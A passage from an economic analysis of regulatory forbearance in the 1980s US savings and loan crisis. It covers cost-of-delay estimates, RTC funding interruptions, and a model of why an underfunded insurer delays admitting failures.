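Hundtofte used this difference to study how forbearance affected state economies. For each year from 1984 to 1988, he calculated the share of a state's banking assets held by institutions that had too little capital but stayed open, then added up the yearly shares. He could not simply compare this total with economic growth, because regulators might have been more lenient in states where the economy was weak.

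To get around this problem, he looked for differences in forbearance that had nothing to do with a state's economy in the 1980s. One was whether the state had ever chartered savings banks, as only 19 did. States without them depended more on FSLIC. Having chartered savings banks a century earlier should have had little effect on a state's economy in the 1980s, except through how regulators treated its thrifts. The first American savings bank opened in Philadelphia in 1816, and savings banks were more common near there, so he compared states only with others in the same broad region.

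States with savings bank charters tended to have less forbearance, as one would expect if the FDIC, the richer insurer, closed failed institutions faster. However, the FDIC also had more staff and was more independent of the industry, and the study does not separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of money. The FDIC sometimes delayed too, keeping many weak savings banks open with net worth certificates. Closing all of them might have used up its fund.

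Hundtofte's other comparison also suggests that money was not the only cause. He measured how much forbearance thrifts received in neighboring states in the same Home Loan Bank district. The same fund insured thrifts in all twelve districts, yet some districts were persistently slower than others to close failed thrifts. People who had worked on closures told him that districts differed in management style, and they gave reasons for slow closures that had nothing to do with the fund's capital. Districts also differed in staffing and in how quickly they hired.

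### When the Resolution Trust Corporation ran short

The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC), which took over closing failed thrifts from FSLIC, ran out of money more than once. This makes it possible to compare the same agency with and without funds.

To close a failed thrift, the RTC needed both money it could repay and money to cover losses. If the thrift owed depositors $100 million and had loans worth $80 million, the RTC could borrow $80 million from a Treasury lending agency and repay it when the loans sold. The other $20 million was a loss, which only Congress could fund. Without that money, the RTC could not finish the closure, however many loans it had available to sell.

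After a slow start, the RTC could close about 75 thrifts or more each quarter. CBO director Reischauer (1991) told a House subcommittee that the RTC had closed 155 in the second quarter of 1990 but only 22 in the first quarter of 1991, when it was waiting for Congress to approve more money. Congress approved $30 billion that March. By September the RTC had committed nearly all of it and could not ask for bids on more thrifts because it did not know when more money would come.

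In December 1991 Congress provided another $25 billion, but only until April 1, 1992. The RTC used about $7 billion before the deadline, and the other $18 billion expired. Its closures then "effectively halted again," according to Reischauer (1992). Congress did not release the unused money until December 1993.

This is better evidence for the effect of money than the comparison between the FDIC and FSLIC. The RTC had the same legal duties throughout and had built up its staff by 1991, yet its pace fell sharply when its funding stopped. The drop from 155 to 22 exaggerates the effect because the earlier quarter was unusually busy, but 22 was still less than a third of what the agency could normally handle.

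Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* lists 144 RTC failures in 1991, 59 in 1992 and 9 in 1993. These figures are less useful for this comparison because they count thrifts in the year the government took them over, which could be long before the RTC sold or liquidated them. The numbers also fell partly because fewer thrifts were failing.

Lack of money does not explain why some insolvent thrifts stayed under their own managers, because the government could take over a thrift without having the money to close it. At the end of 1991, 33 such thrifts, with $41 billion in assets, were still operating. Most had been insolvent for more than a year, and a significant number since the early or middle 1980s. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which had replaced the Bank Board as the industry's supervisor, could have taken them over without any RTC money. It dealt with 24 of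 them in the first four months of 1992, which Reischauer called tardy.

### Cost per dollar of failed assets

Thrift failures became more expensive relative to the thrifts' assets during the 1980s. By the FDIC history's figures, thrifts that failed in 1984 cost about 16 cents per dollar of their assets, and those that failed in 1988 cost about 48 cents. Kane and Yu reproduce a similar series from a CBO study, which also shows how long the thrifts had been insolvent by tangible net worth before the government resolved them.

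| Year | Thrifts resolved | Average months insolvent | Cost per dollar of assets (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 63 | 12.9 | 4.6 |
| 1984 | 22 | 23.4 | 14.6 |
| 1986 | 46 | 30.6 | 24.6 |
| 1988 | 205 | 42.0 | 31.0 |
| 1989 | 37 | 42.4 | 58.0 |
| 1990 | 316 | 49.0 | 28.4 |
| 1991 (projected) | 288 | 55.0 | 26.1 |

CBO's figure for 1988 is lower than the FDIC's mainly because it omits 18 thrifts that FSLIC stabilized for $6.8 billion without finding a permanent buyer, and because it uses FSLIC's estimates from the time of the deals. Including the 18 thrifts, those estimates totaled $38 billion for the year. By August 1990 the FDIC had raised the total to $47 billion.

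Up to 1989, costs rose with the length of the delay. But more of the later failures came from bad loans on commercial property, which would have been expensive even if the Bank Board had acted immediately, and real estate prices fell in Texas and elsewhere. In 1990 and 1991 the cost per dollar fell to half its 1989 peak, although the thrifts had been insolvent for longer than ever. The 1989 peak probably reflects the few extreme cases that the government could not postpone. To measure the cost of delay, researchers therefore have to estimate what the same thrifts would have cost if the government had closed them earlier.

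### CBO's estimate of $66 billion

CBO made the best-known estimate in 1991. It studied 1,130 thrifts that the government had resolved since 1980 or expected to resolve in 1991, at a total cost of $127 billion in 1990 dollars. CBO estimated that closing each thrift when it first became insolvent, measured by tangible net worth, would have cost about $61 billion in total. Delay added the other $66 billion, roughly doubling the cost. Reischauer told Congress that these thrifts had stayed open for an average of 38 months after becoming insolvent.

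DeGennaro and Thomson point out that CBO studied only thrifts that eventually failed. Suppose ten thrifts are insolvent and closing each one immediately would cost the insurer $10 million, or $100 million in all. If the insurer waits, and three thrifts recover at no cost while the other seven fail at $20 million each, it pays $140 million, so waiting has cost it $40 million. A researcher who looks only at the seven failures compares $140 million with the $70 million it would have cost to close them immediately, and concludes that waiting cost $70 million. The difference is the $30 million the insurer saved by not closing the three that recovered.

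The bias in CBO's estimate could be large. Of the 222 thrifts that were insolvent in 1982, 65 were solvent again four years later. If thrifts recovered in the same proportion throughout the decade, and those that recovered would have been as expensive to close early as the others, closing them too would have added about $25 billion to the $61 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because the thrifts that recovered likely had smaller shortfalls to begin with.

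CBO also adjusted for inflation but not for interest. If the government had paid earlier, it would have had to borrow earlier. At an interest rate 4 percentage points above inflation, 38 months of interest on $61 billion comes to about $8 billion, which should be subtracted from the cost of delay.

Later loss figures suggest a third correction. More than half of the $127 billion was for thrifts resolved in 1990 and 1991, when property prices were low and officials expected heavy losses. CBO put their cost at 26 to 28 cents per dollar of assets, but Curry and Shibut's final figures imply that the RTC lost only about 21 cents per dollar over its whole life. Applying that rate to the 1990 and 1991 thrifts would reduce the total by roughly $17 billion, although it would probably also reduce the estimated cost of closing them early.

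These corrections overlap, but together they could plausibly cut the $66 billion by half or more. One correction would raise it. When an insolvent thrift recovered, its private owners kept the profits, even though the government would have paid if the thrift had failed. If the government had taken over these thrifts and sold them after they recovered, it would have received some of those profits.

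### Closing the weak thrifts in 1980

DeGennaro and Thomson avoided the selection problem by choosing thrifts based on their capital at the end of 1979 rather than whether they later failed. At that time, 996 of the 4,038 thrifts that FSLIC insured did not meet their capital requirements. The researchers left out the 44 that closed or merged during 1980 and followed the other 952 until July 1992.

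For each thrift, they estimated the market value of its assets and liabilities at the interest rates of December 1979. This gave the cost of closing it promptly, *L*. If the government closed the thrift *t* years later at a cost of *C*, they discounted that cost at the interest rate on government bonds, *r*. The cost of delay is the difference between the two totals:

$$\text{Cost of delay}=\sum \frac{C}{(1+r)^{t}}-\sum L$$

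Prompt closure would have cost $8.4 billion, including legal and administrative expenses. By July 1992 the government had closed 361 of the thrifts as independent institutions, at a cost of $49.7 billion. In 1980 money that was $20.3 billion, so waiting cost about $12 billion, or nearly 60 percent of the later bill. With less favorable assumptions about how long the thrifts' loans and deposits would last, prompt closure would have cost up to $14.7 billion and waiting would have cost an extra $5.6 billion. (The paper gives this difference as $6.7 billion, which appears to be an arithmetic error.)

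These figures leave out some costs of waiting. Another 103 thrifts in the sample merged into thrifts outside it that later failed, and those failures cost $12.1 billion in 1980 dollars. DeGennaro and Thomson excluded this cost because they could not tell how much of it came from the thrifts in their sample.

But the comparison relies on hindsight. Interest rates rose much further in 1980 and 1981, and mortgages lost much more of their value. If FSLIC had sold these thrifts' mortgages in 1980, the buyers would have taken that loss. Part of the estimated saving would therefore have been a transfer from the buyers to the insurance fund, not a gain for the country.

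FSLIC had $6.5 billion in reserves at the end of 1980, enough to pay most of the estimated $8.4 billion cost of closing these thrifts. But the thrifts reported a combined tangible net worth of about $5.6 billion, because their accounts did not show the fall in the value of their mortgages. The Bank Board would have had to close hundreds of thrifts that were solvent on their books. By the time the books showed the losses, FSLIC could no longer pay for them.

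### Whether it was too late by 1986

Lawrence White, an economist who served on the Bank Board in its last years, argued in 1991 that by 1986 FSLIC could no longer have reduced its losses by much. He reasoned that most of the bad loans had been made by then, so quick closures would mainly have revealed existing losses. White had an interest in this conclusion because it made his term on the Board look less costly, but GAO had made a somewhat similar estimate before he joined.

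In September 1986 GAO calculated that keeping 367 insolvent thrifts open for two years from December 1985 could cost FSLIC more than $1.4 billion if interest rates did not change. Waiting would save money only if rates fell. The $1.4 billion was small compared with the $16 billion to $22 billion that FSLIC expected its troubled thrifts to cost. But the Bank Board could not say how many bad loans the thrifts held, and bad loans had caused the largest recent failures. In 1987, the tangible net worth of the thrifts in FSLIC's caseload fell by $6.4 billion.

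George Benston and Mike Carhill went further than White in a 1992 study of thrifts' financial reports from 1985 to 1989. According to Kane and Yu, they found that many troubled thrifts had not taken excessive risks, and concluded that forbearance had been profitable for taxpayers. That could be true if enough thrifts recovered, but the finding about risk does not prove it, because a minority of reckless thrifts could still have lost more than the cautious ones saved.

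Kane and Yu used the same reports to estimate the cost directly. They calculated the market value of every FSLIC-insured thrift, grouping its assets and liabilities by type and by the time until each matured or its interest rate changed. Between 23 and 37 percent of thrifts were insolvent by this measure. Their combined shortfall rose from $31.8 billion at the end of 1985 to $50.7 billion at the end of 1988.

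Kane and Yu then compared closing all insolvent thrifts at the end of each year with waiting one more year. They assumed that selling a failed thrift's assets would cost 9 percent of their value.

| End of year, $ billion | Close all now | Wait one year | Gain from waiting | Shortfall of newly insolvent thrifts a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 83.7 | 93.5 | −9.8 | 10.4 |
| 1986 | 108.3 | 92.6 | +15.7 | 4.2 |
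| 1987 | 88.6 | 100.7 | −12.1 | 23.5 |
| 1988 | 96.2 | 67.2 | +29.0 | 18.1 |

Waiting saved money in two of the four years, mainly because some of the thrifts recovered, and produced a net gain of $22.8 billion over all four. But other thrifts became insolvent during the same years, with a combined shortfall of $56.2 billion. Forbearance probably caused some of these failures, because insolvent thrifts bid up deposit rates and reduced profits across the industry. On these figures, waiting lost money overall if forbearance caused more than about 40 percent of the new shortfall. Kane and Yu think it did lose money overall, but they do not estimate that percentage.

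The result also depends on what the government should have earned for its risk. By leaving an insolvent thrift open, FSLIC was in effect investing in it, and a private investor would have expected a high return for taking such a risk. Kane and Yu therefore added 20 percent of the shortfall to the cost of waiting each year. DeGennaro and Thomson used only the government's borrowing cost, which makes waiting look cheaper. The higher rate is appropriate for judging whether forbearance was a good investment, and the lower one for estimating how much more cash taxpayers had to pay.

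Kane and Yu's figures allow a test of White's claim at the lower rate. Closing every insolvent thrift at the end of 1985 would have cost $84 billion. The government instead spent about $50 billion on resolutions through September 1989, and closing the thrifts that were still insolvent would then have cost another $87 billion. Discounted to 1985 at 8 percent a year, these later costs total about $106 billion, so waiting accounted for $22 billion, or 21 percent, of that total. If selling assets costs 15 percent of their value instead of 9, waiting accounted for only about $10 billion, or 8 percent.

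This supports White up to a point. Most of the loss already existed at the end of 1985, although saving $10 billion to $22 billion would still have mattered. The calculation attributes every new insolvency to waiting, which pushes the estimate of the added cost too high. But it also relies on a property price index that understated the fall in the late 1980s, which probably pushes the estimate too low.

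### Costs outside the insurance fund

Forbearance also affected people who had nothing to do with a failed thrift. Hundtofte found that states with more forbearance had a stronger housing boom until 1989 and a deeper slump afterward. Compared with a state a quarter of the way up the range of forbearance, a state three-quarters of the way up had house prices that grew about 2.2 percentage points faster during the years of forbearance and about 4.5 points slower after it ended.

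The effect on total output was unclear during the boom. After 1989, a one-standard-deviation increase in forbearance was associated with about 1 percentage point less economic growth a year, compared with average growth of 3 percent. Among counties near state borders, income growth was 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points lower on the side with more forbearance. These differences between states do not measure the loss to the whole American economy, but they suggest that delay brought some growth forward and then made the recession of 1990 and 1991 worse.

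CBO estimated in 1992 that the thrift crisis had cost the economy $200 billion in lost output from 1981 to 1990, and would cost about $500 billion by 2000. Most of the loss came from money that went into unneeded buildings and other poor investments. The estimate covers the whole crisis, including bad lending that would have happened without the delay.

Other economists suggested that insolvent thrifts had raised the Treasury's borrowing costs by as much as $100 billion a year, because they used insured deposits to compete for the same savers. That seems far too high. The public held a little over $2 trillion of federal debt at the end of the 1980s, so an extra $100 billion a year would mean the thrifts had raised the interest rate on all of it by more than 4 percentage points.

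### The final bill

Curry and Shibut of the FDIC added up the cost, through the end of 1999, of cleaning up 1,043 thrifts that failed from 1986 to 1995.

| $ billion | Thrift industry | Taxpayers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSLIC's failures | 22.0 | 41.0 | 63.0 |
| RTC's failures | 7.1 | 75.6 | 82.7 |
| Tax breaks and extra interest | 0 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| **Total** | **29.1** | **123.8** | **152.9** |

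Earlier failures would add less than $4 billion. The total leaves out most of the interest on government borrowing, which some published figures of up to $500 billion include. Curry and Shibut object that including the interest counts the same cost twice, since the present value of a loan's repayments equals the amount borrowed. The total also leaves out the cost of the goodwill lawsuits, which were still under way.

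The crisis cost much less than officials had feared. In 1991 CBO expected it to cost $215 billion in total, but interest rates then fell and property prices recovered. Some of the thrifts that the RTC closed late may therefore have cost less than if it had closed them in 1990 and had to sell their property into a weak market.

Curry and Shibut name delays in funding FSLIC and the RTC as one of ten causes of the crisis, but they don't estimate how much each contributed. If lack of money was the main reason for delay only from the end of 1985, then by the calculation from Kane and Yu's figures, that delay accounted for roughly 8 to 21 percent of the final bill, or about $12 billion to $32 billion. The share would be larger if the shortage also kept thrifts open in 1983 and 1984, when bad lending was growing quickly and FSLIC still reported more than $5 billion in reserves.

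## Why a body that cannot pay avoids admitting a failure

FSLIC's officials had several reasons to leave failed thrifts open, including a lack of money. A simple model isolates this reason. It applies to any public body whose officials must both declare a failure and pay to fix it, and it shows when an empty fund leads to delay even when delay is wasteful.

### A failure larger than the fund

Fixing a failure now costs *L*. If the officials leave it alone for a year, it disappears with probability *q*. Otherwise the cost grows by a fraction *g*, to *L*(1+*g*). The expected cost of waiting is therefore (1−*q*)(1+*g*)*L*, and fixing the failure now is cheaper for society when

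$$(1-q)(1+g)>1$$

The size of the fund does not appear in this condition. Being short of money does not make delay any cheaper for society.

Suppose *L* is 25, *q* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5. The 25 matches a later estimate, in billions of dollars, of the cost of closing the thrifts that were insolvent at the end of 1982, but the other two numbers are invented. If the officials wait, they have a 20 percent chance of paying nothing and an 80 percent chance of paying $37.5 billion. The expected cost of waiting is $30 billion, so acting now saves $5 billion on average.

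The body has funds *B* of 6.3, which is what FSLIC held. To fix the failure, its officials must announce that they are 18.7 short and ask somebody else for the money. They may lose their jobs, their independence or the public's confidence. This penalty, *A*, is measured in the same units as the other costs, so a penalty of 10 means the officials would let the public lose 10 to avoid it. If they expect to have left office by next year, they compare 25 + *A* with 30, and they wait if *A* is more than 5.

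Officials who may still be in office have less to gain from waiting. If *p* is the chance that they will bear the same penalty next year when the failure persists, they wait when

$$A\,[1-(1-q)p]>L\,[(1-q)(1+g)-1]$$

If they have an even chance of still being responsible, they wait only if the penalty is above 8.3. If they are certain to be responsible, they wait only if it is above 25, because there is still a 20 percent chance that the failure will disappear and nobody will have to announce it.

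These officials care about the whole public cost, but officials who count only their own fund's money will wait even without a penalty. The most they can pay now is 6.3. If they wait, they have an 80 percent chance of paying 6.3 next year, an expected cost of about 5. Someone else pays for any growth in the failure, so they don't count it.

### Why size matters

If the failure costs 5 instead of 25, the fund can pay, so there is no shortage to announce. Acting now costs 5, while waiting has an expected cost of 6. The officials' fear of having to announce a shortage also becomes a reason to act promptly, because in a year the same failure could cost 7.5, which is more than the 6.3 they have.

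The next table compares failures of three sizes for officials who expect to leave within the year and face a fixed penalty of 10 for announcing a shortage.

| Cost of fixing it now | Shortage to announce | Cost to officials of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 | Act |
| 25 | 18.7 | 35 | 30 | Wait |
| 60 | 53.7 | 70 | 72 | Act |

The officials admit the smallest and largest failures but hide the one in between. They admit the largest because waiting would waste a fifth of its cost of 60, which is more than the penalty. With a fixed penalty, they hide only failures that cost between 6.3 and 50.

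A fixed penalty is probably unrealistic. Officials who overspend slightly can quietly ask for more money, while a shortage several times the size of the fund brings hearings and resignations. If the penalty is half the shortage, it is 9.4 for the failure of 25 and 26.9 for the failure of 60. The officials now hide both, along with every other failure above 10.5. In this version, officials are less likely to admit larger failures, which are also the ones where delay wastes the most.

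That result depends on how long the officials expect to stay. A penalty that grows with the shortage will be bigger next year, which gives officials who expect to stay a reason to admit the failure now. In the case of 25, officials would rather admit it now if they see more than about a 35 percent chance of still being responsible. The model therefore predicts the most concealment where the failure is large compared with the fund and officials change jobs often.

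One delay can lead to another. With the fixed penalty of 10, the officials in charge of the failure of 25 wait. If the failure persists, their successors face a cost of 37.5. Waiting again would waste 7.5, still less than the penalty, so they wait too. If it persists into the third year, the cost is 56.25 and waiting would waste 11.25, more than the penalty, so the officials act. The expected cost over the whole sequence is 36 instead of 25. If the first officials had foreseen this, they would have compared 36 with the 35 that acting immediately would cost them, including the penalty, and would have narrowly preferred to act.

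The model treats the failure as a single event, whereas FSLIC's involved hundreds of thrifts. With a fund of 6.3, officials can fix a quarter of a failure of 25 without asking for help, which saves about 1.3 of the 5 that fixing all of it would save. But this would leave nothing for the next small failure, and an empty fund is hard to hide. Officials may therefore fix less than they can afford.

### What a backstop changes

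A backstop is outside money, such as a Treasury credit line, that officials can use when their fund runs short. If it provides at least *L* − *B*, here 18.7, the officials have no shortage to announce. They compare the cost of fixing the failure now, 25, with the expected cost of waiting, 30, and fix it. Society still pays the full 25, some of it through the backstop, but avoids the additional 5 expected from waiting.

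Backup funding works only if officials can draw on it without first making the announcement they fear. The Treasury's power to buy Home Loan Bank debt did not meet this condition, because officials first had to certify the need to Congress.

The backstop must also come early or grow with the problem. If the failure persists for a year, the shortage rises from 18.7 to 31.2, and the original credit line is too small. A partial backstop may still help. With a credit line of 10, the officials can raise 16.3 and must announce a shortage of 8.7. If the penalty is fixed at 10, the smaller shortage does not reduce it, so they would still wait. If the penalty is half of the shortage, it falls to about 4.4, which is less than the 5 they save by acting, so they admit the failure even though they still cannot fully pay for it.

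When a backstop is generous, managers of institutions at risk of failing may take more risk because they also know the money is available. This model leaves out that effect.

### When waiting is right

One objection is that waiting is sometimes the right decision. In the model, waiting costs society less when *q* is above *g*/(1+*g*), which is one-third when *g* is 0.5. If there is a 40 percent chance that the failure will disappear, the expected cost of waiting is 22.5, and even officials with unlimited money should wait. *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* (Kasa and Spiegel, 1999) cites two theoretical studies that explain forbearance by the option value of waiting. Closing a bank is irreversible, so a supervisor who waits keeps an option that has some value.

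Good supervision can also make waiting cheaper. If officials stop a failed institution from growing and taking new risks, *g* might be 0.2 instead of 0.5. The expected cost of waiting is then 24, less than the 25 for acting now, even though recovery is no more likely.

Of the 222 thrifts that were insolvent in 1982, 29 percent were solvent again four years later. If all of them would have cost the same to close in 1982, waiting saved money only if the cost of closing the others rose by less than 41 percent in those four years. The real limit was probably lower, since the thrifts that recovered were likely cheaper to close.

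But the objection supports only delaying the repair, which officials can do without hiding the failure. They can publish their estimate, explain why they are waiting, and ask for standby money in case they are wrong. The chance of recovery has to be much higher to justify silence than to justify waiting. With *g* at 0.5, a one-in-three chance is enough to justify waiting. For the fund of 6.3 to cover even the expected cost of waiting, the chance would have to be 83 percent. If the chance is between those two figures, officials may be right to wait but wrong to say that they have enough money.

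The average cost is also less reassuring when thrifts all depend on interest rates, because they may recover or fail together. The total cost of several hundred thrifts will be near the expected one if they recover or fail independently, but if they fail together, a fund that could pay the average cost will be far too small.

### Threats that officials will not carry out

Officials can delay closing a bank even when they have the money and everybody knows the facts. *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (Mailath and Mester, 1994) examines which closure policies are credible for a single bank when the regulator knows its condition and cannot bail it out. The best policy to announce in advance may not be the one the regulator wants to follow when the time comes.

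In the model above, suppose the officials announce that they will close any institution that takes a large gamble. One does so anyway, and it now has a 40 percent chance of recovering. Closing it would cost 25 and waiting has an expected cost of 22.5, so the officials do not carry out the threat. If the institution's managers can work this out beforehand, the threat does not deter them. The officials' choice does not depend on how much money they have, so a larger fund would not help. A binding rule might, but legislators find it hard to write one. Kasa and Spiegel, drawing on Mailath and Mester, note that the American banking law of 1991 called for prompt action against weak banks. The law also told regulators to use the least costly method and left them to judge which one that was.

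The problem gets worse when many institutions fail together. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models two banks with insured deposits and a regulator who wants to maximize the banks' output minus the cost of dealing with failures. If one bank fails, the other can buy it. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders, who cannot run a bank as well. The regulator must then either bail out the banks or sell them to outsiders at a low price.

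In an example with invented numbers, each bank owes its depositors $100 million. After failing, it is worth $76 million to bankers and $60 million to outsiders, so selling it to outsiders wastes $16 million. A bailout avoids that waste, but the regulator then has to raise the full $100 million for depositors, $60 million more than if it had sold the bank. If raising each dollar quickly costs society an extra 20 cents, for instance through higher taxes, the additional $60 million costs society $12 million. That is less than the $16 million a sale would waste, so the regulator bails out both banks.

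The banks' owners can predict this before they choose their investments. If only one bank fails, the other's owner can buy it for $60 million and gain $16 million. If both fail, the regulator bails them out, and each owner keeps part of a bank worth $76 million. Owners who would keep more than 21 percent do better if both banks fail, so both banks invest in the same industry. The regulator could take a larger stake in the rescued banks, but owners with too small a share have little reason to manage them well. If owners need half of the profits to manage well, the regulator cannot take enough to remove the incentive to fail together.

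In that case, the regulator would often do better to promise in advance to sell both banks to outsiders if they both fail. With these numbers, the promise is worth making if each bank's first investment has more than a 25 percent chance of success. But once both banks have failed, the regulator no longer wants to keep the promise.

The officials' policy can also affect the size of the failure, which the simple model took as given. If officials deal promptly with small failures and leave large ones alone, the institutions they supervise have a reason to take the same risks and fail at the same time. Acharya and Yorulmazer mention interest and mortgage rates among the risks that banks can share. They find that small banks have a stronger incentive to share risks, because a small bank cannot buy a large one that fails. Thrifts needed little incentive to do so, since holding long mortgages was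 their normal business.

In their model, however, a shortage of money discourages the regulator from keeping failed banks open, the opposite of its effect on FSLIC. If raising a dollar costs an extra 30 cents instead of 20, the additional cash for a bailout costs $18 million, and the regulator sells both banks. Acharya and Yorulmazer similarly expect that a regulator who had to balance the budget would liquidate too many banks. A shortage of money leads to delay only when delay is the option that needs the least cash. In their model, a failed bank cannot pay its depositors, so keeping it open takes more cash than selling it. An insolvent thrift could usually pay its depositors, so keeping it open took no immediate cash from FSLIC.

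### What a closure reveals about the regulator

In the simple model, the penalty came from announcing a shortage. Officials may also fear that a closure will make them look incompetent, even when the fund is full. Kasa and Spiegel say that *Self-Interested Bank Regulation*, by Boot and Thakor (1993), attributes forbearance to a conflict of interest between the regulator and the taxpayer. *Information Management in Banking Crises*, by Shapiro and Skeie (2013), describes Boot and Thakor's model as one without bailouts, in which the regulator privately knows how well it can tell sound banks from weak ones. The regulator chooses closures partly to protect its reputation, so some of its choices are inefficient.

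A public-spirited regulator might hide a failure for a related reason. Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, assume that one bank's failure makes depositors doubt the regulator's competence, and so every other bank it has approved. Quietly leaving the first bank open can then be the best policy. They also find that a more transparent regulator inspires more confidence before a panic but is less able to stop one.

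Shapiro and Skeie's own model comes closest to FSLIC's problem, because outsiders do not know how easily the regulator can get money. The regulator deals with two banks in turn. It learns whether each is good or bad, and then liquidates it, puts in capital or does nothing. Depositors, who have no insurance, see what the regulator does but do not know the bank's condition or what it costs the regulator to raise funds.

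This invented example fits the assumptions and shows how the regulator chooses. A bad bank has $100 million in deposits and has promised to repay $102 million. The bank's assets will bring in $138 million in good times or $62 million in bad times, which are equally likely. The regulator could sell the assets immediately for $100 million. Any failure costs the rest of society $20 million. To make the bank safe, the regulator must add $40 million.

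| What the regulator does with a bad bank | Calculation ($ million) | Value to society ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidates it | 100 − 20 | 80 |
| Does nothing, and depositors stay | 100 − half of 20 | 90 |
| Adds capital, when each dollar costs an extra 10 cents | 100 − 4 | 96 |
| Adds capital, when each dollar costs an extra 40 cents | 100 − 16 | 84 |

A regulator that can raise money cheaply rescues the bank, while one that can raise it only at high cost prefers to do nothing, provided that depositors do not find out that the bank is bad. If they knew, they would withdraw their $100 million at once, because leaving it in would return only $82 million on average. With these numbers, they stay only if they are at least 90 percent sure that the bank is good.

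How sure they are depends on what they believe about the regulator. Assume that four banks in five are good. When the regulator does nothing, either the bank is good, or it is bad and the regulator's money is expensive. If depositors think there is a 30 percent chance that the money is expensive, the probability that the bank is good is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.3\times 0.2}\approx 0.93$$

The depositors stay, and the bad bank remains hidden. If they think the chance is 50 percent, the result is 0.89, and they leave. So a regulator that is short of money can hide failures only while people believe it probably has enough. This gives officials a reason to exaggerate their resources as well as play down failures.

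Once depositors become suspicious, doing nothing would start a run, so the regulator rescues the bad bank even when money is expensive to raise. It must also put about $15 million into each good bank, which does not need the capital, only to show that the bank is good. The amount has to be large enough that a regulator with a bad bank and expensive funding would gain nothing by doing the same.

How the regulator treats the first bank also affects the second. In Shapiro and Skeie's model, the second bank's owners can gamble, and they are more likely to do so if they expect a rescue. A regulator that can raise money cheaply may therefore leave the first bad bank alone, so that it looks short of money and discourages the gambling. If raising money is expensive, the regulator may rescue the first bank to look well funded and keep the second bank's depositors calm. The model has several equilibria,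 so more than one pattern of behavior is consistent with the same facts. An outsider cannot tell from a single rescue or act of forbearance how much money the regulator has.

The regulator in this model wants the best result for society and has no career to protect, so the model shows that concealment does not require selfish officials. But it fits FSLIC imperfectly. Thrift depositors were insured, so they had to worry more about FSLIC's money than about any one thrift. And the model's regulator can always raise more funds at a price, whereas FSLIC faced something close to a fixed limit. Shapiro and Skeie suggest that the signals might reverse under a fixed limit, because a regulator that rescues the first bank has less money left for the second.

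### Money that makes disclosure safer

Shapiro and Skeie also let the regulator publish stress tests, which in their model reveal exactly which banks are bad. When confidence is low, both types of regulator publish them to protect the good banks from runs. When confidence is high, a regulator whose funds are costly to raise prefers not to test, because a test would force it to deal with the bad banks. The incentive to reveal problems is therefore weakest before a crisis, when fixing them may be cheapest.

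Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017), in *Runs versus Lemons*, asked how much a government should disclose about banks during a crisis. Economists use "lemon" for a product whose defects the buyer cannot see. If lenders do not know which banks are lemons, they are wary of them all, and good banks cannot borrow on reasonable terms. Disclosure solves that problem but may start runs on the banks it exposes as weak. Disclosure is less risky for a government that can afford to support those banks, so in the model, governments with strong finances are more likely to run informative stress tests.

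It also shows that governments with strong finances can end up spending less. An earlier draft by Faria e Castro and colleagues (2014) lists two uses for a government's money: stopping runs and unfreezing credit markets. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that two banks out of ten are bad, that a guarantee costs 3 for each bad bank, and that a subsidy costs 1 for every bank. A rich government can name the two bad banks and guarantee their debts for 6, and the other eight can then borrow normally. A poor government that says nothing may have to subsidize lending to all ten, which costs 10.

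In the simple model, a backstop saved money because officials acted sooner, whereas here it saves money because they can be more precise. In both cases, the government may need much more money available than it ends up spending. The guarantee for two banks has to be large enough to convince everyone who might withdraw from them, even if few of them do.

### Telling the motives apart

An outsider who sees a failed institution still open cannot tell whether officials lack the money to close it, expect a recovery, are protecting their careers or fear a panic. But each reason would lead officials to respond differently when circumstances change.

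| Motive | What should end the delay | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to pay | New money, with the same officials and the same forecasts | A change of officials |
| Hope of recovery | Worse forecasts | New money |
| Career concern | New officials, who can blame the old ones | New money, or worse forecasts |
| Fear of panic | A guarantee that depositors believe | New money that depositors do not know about |

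The best evidence that officials delay because they cannot pay would come from a sudden change in funding unrelated to the condition of the failed institutions, such as a delay in Congress over a separate dispute. If officials stop acting when the money stops and start again when it returns, hope and career concerns are poor explanations, since neither should follow the same timetable. The interruptions in the Resolution Trust Corporation's funding come close to this, but they are evidence more about paying for failures than about admitting them, because the government had already taken over the thrifts awaiting resolution.

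Another test is to compare failures of different sizes. As failures get larger, the hope of recovery, the embarrassment and the risk of panic should all change gradually. Only inability to pay should cause a sharp drop in admissions once the cost exceeds the available money. If officials promptly admit failures they can barely afford but delay admitting those that cost slightly more, the shortage of money is the likely reason.

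Officials usually make the cost estimates, which complicates this test but also provides another one. A body that wants to avoid announcing a shortage has a reason to estimate costs just below its resources, while independent auditors with the same data would not. If official estimates repeatedly stay within the budget and later turn out to be too low, the budget has probably influenced them. In 1988, FSLIC estimated costs of $22 billion when it expected to have about $28 billion, which fits this pattern, although one case could be a coincidence.

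Internal records help identify honest hope, because officials who expect a recovery will make private forecasts similar to their public statements. If the private forecasts are much worse, hope is not the explanation, but any of the other three motives could be.

If officials hide failures to protect their careers, they should delay bad news until after an election or until they leave, and their successors should announce inherited failures soon after arriving. Officials would also hide embarrassing failures that were small enough for the fund to pay for easily. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite research by Brown and Dinc that links delays in announcing bank failures to elections in 21 emerging markets. Brown and Dinc also found that governments took longer to act when a country's other banks were weak, even after allowing for the electoral cycle. Either a shortage of money or a shortage of healthy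 buyers could explain that delay.

Fear of panic is the hardest motive to separate from inability to pay, because depositors often panic when they think the insurer has no money. Officials who fear only a panic should be willing to act quietly, for example by arranging a merger without publicity, and to tell legislators the truth in private. Officials who cannot pay gain little from secrecy, since a secret closure costs as much as a public one. A public guarantee that calms depositors but provides no cash would also help distinguish the two, because officials who feared only a panic should then act, but those without money would still have to wait.

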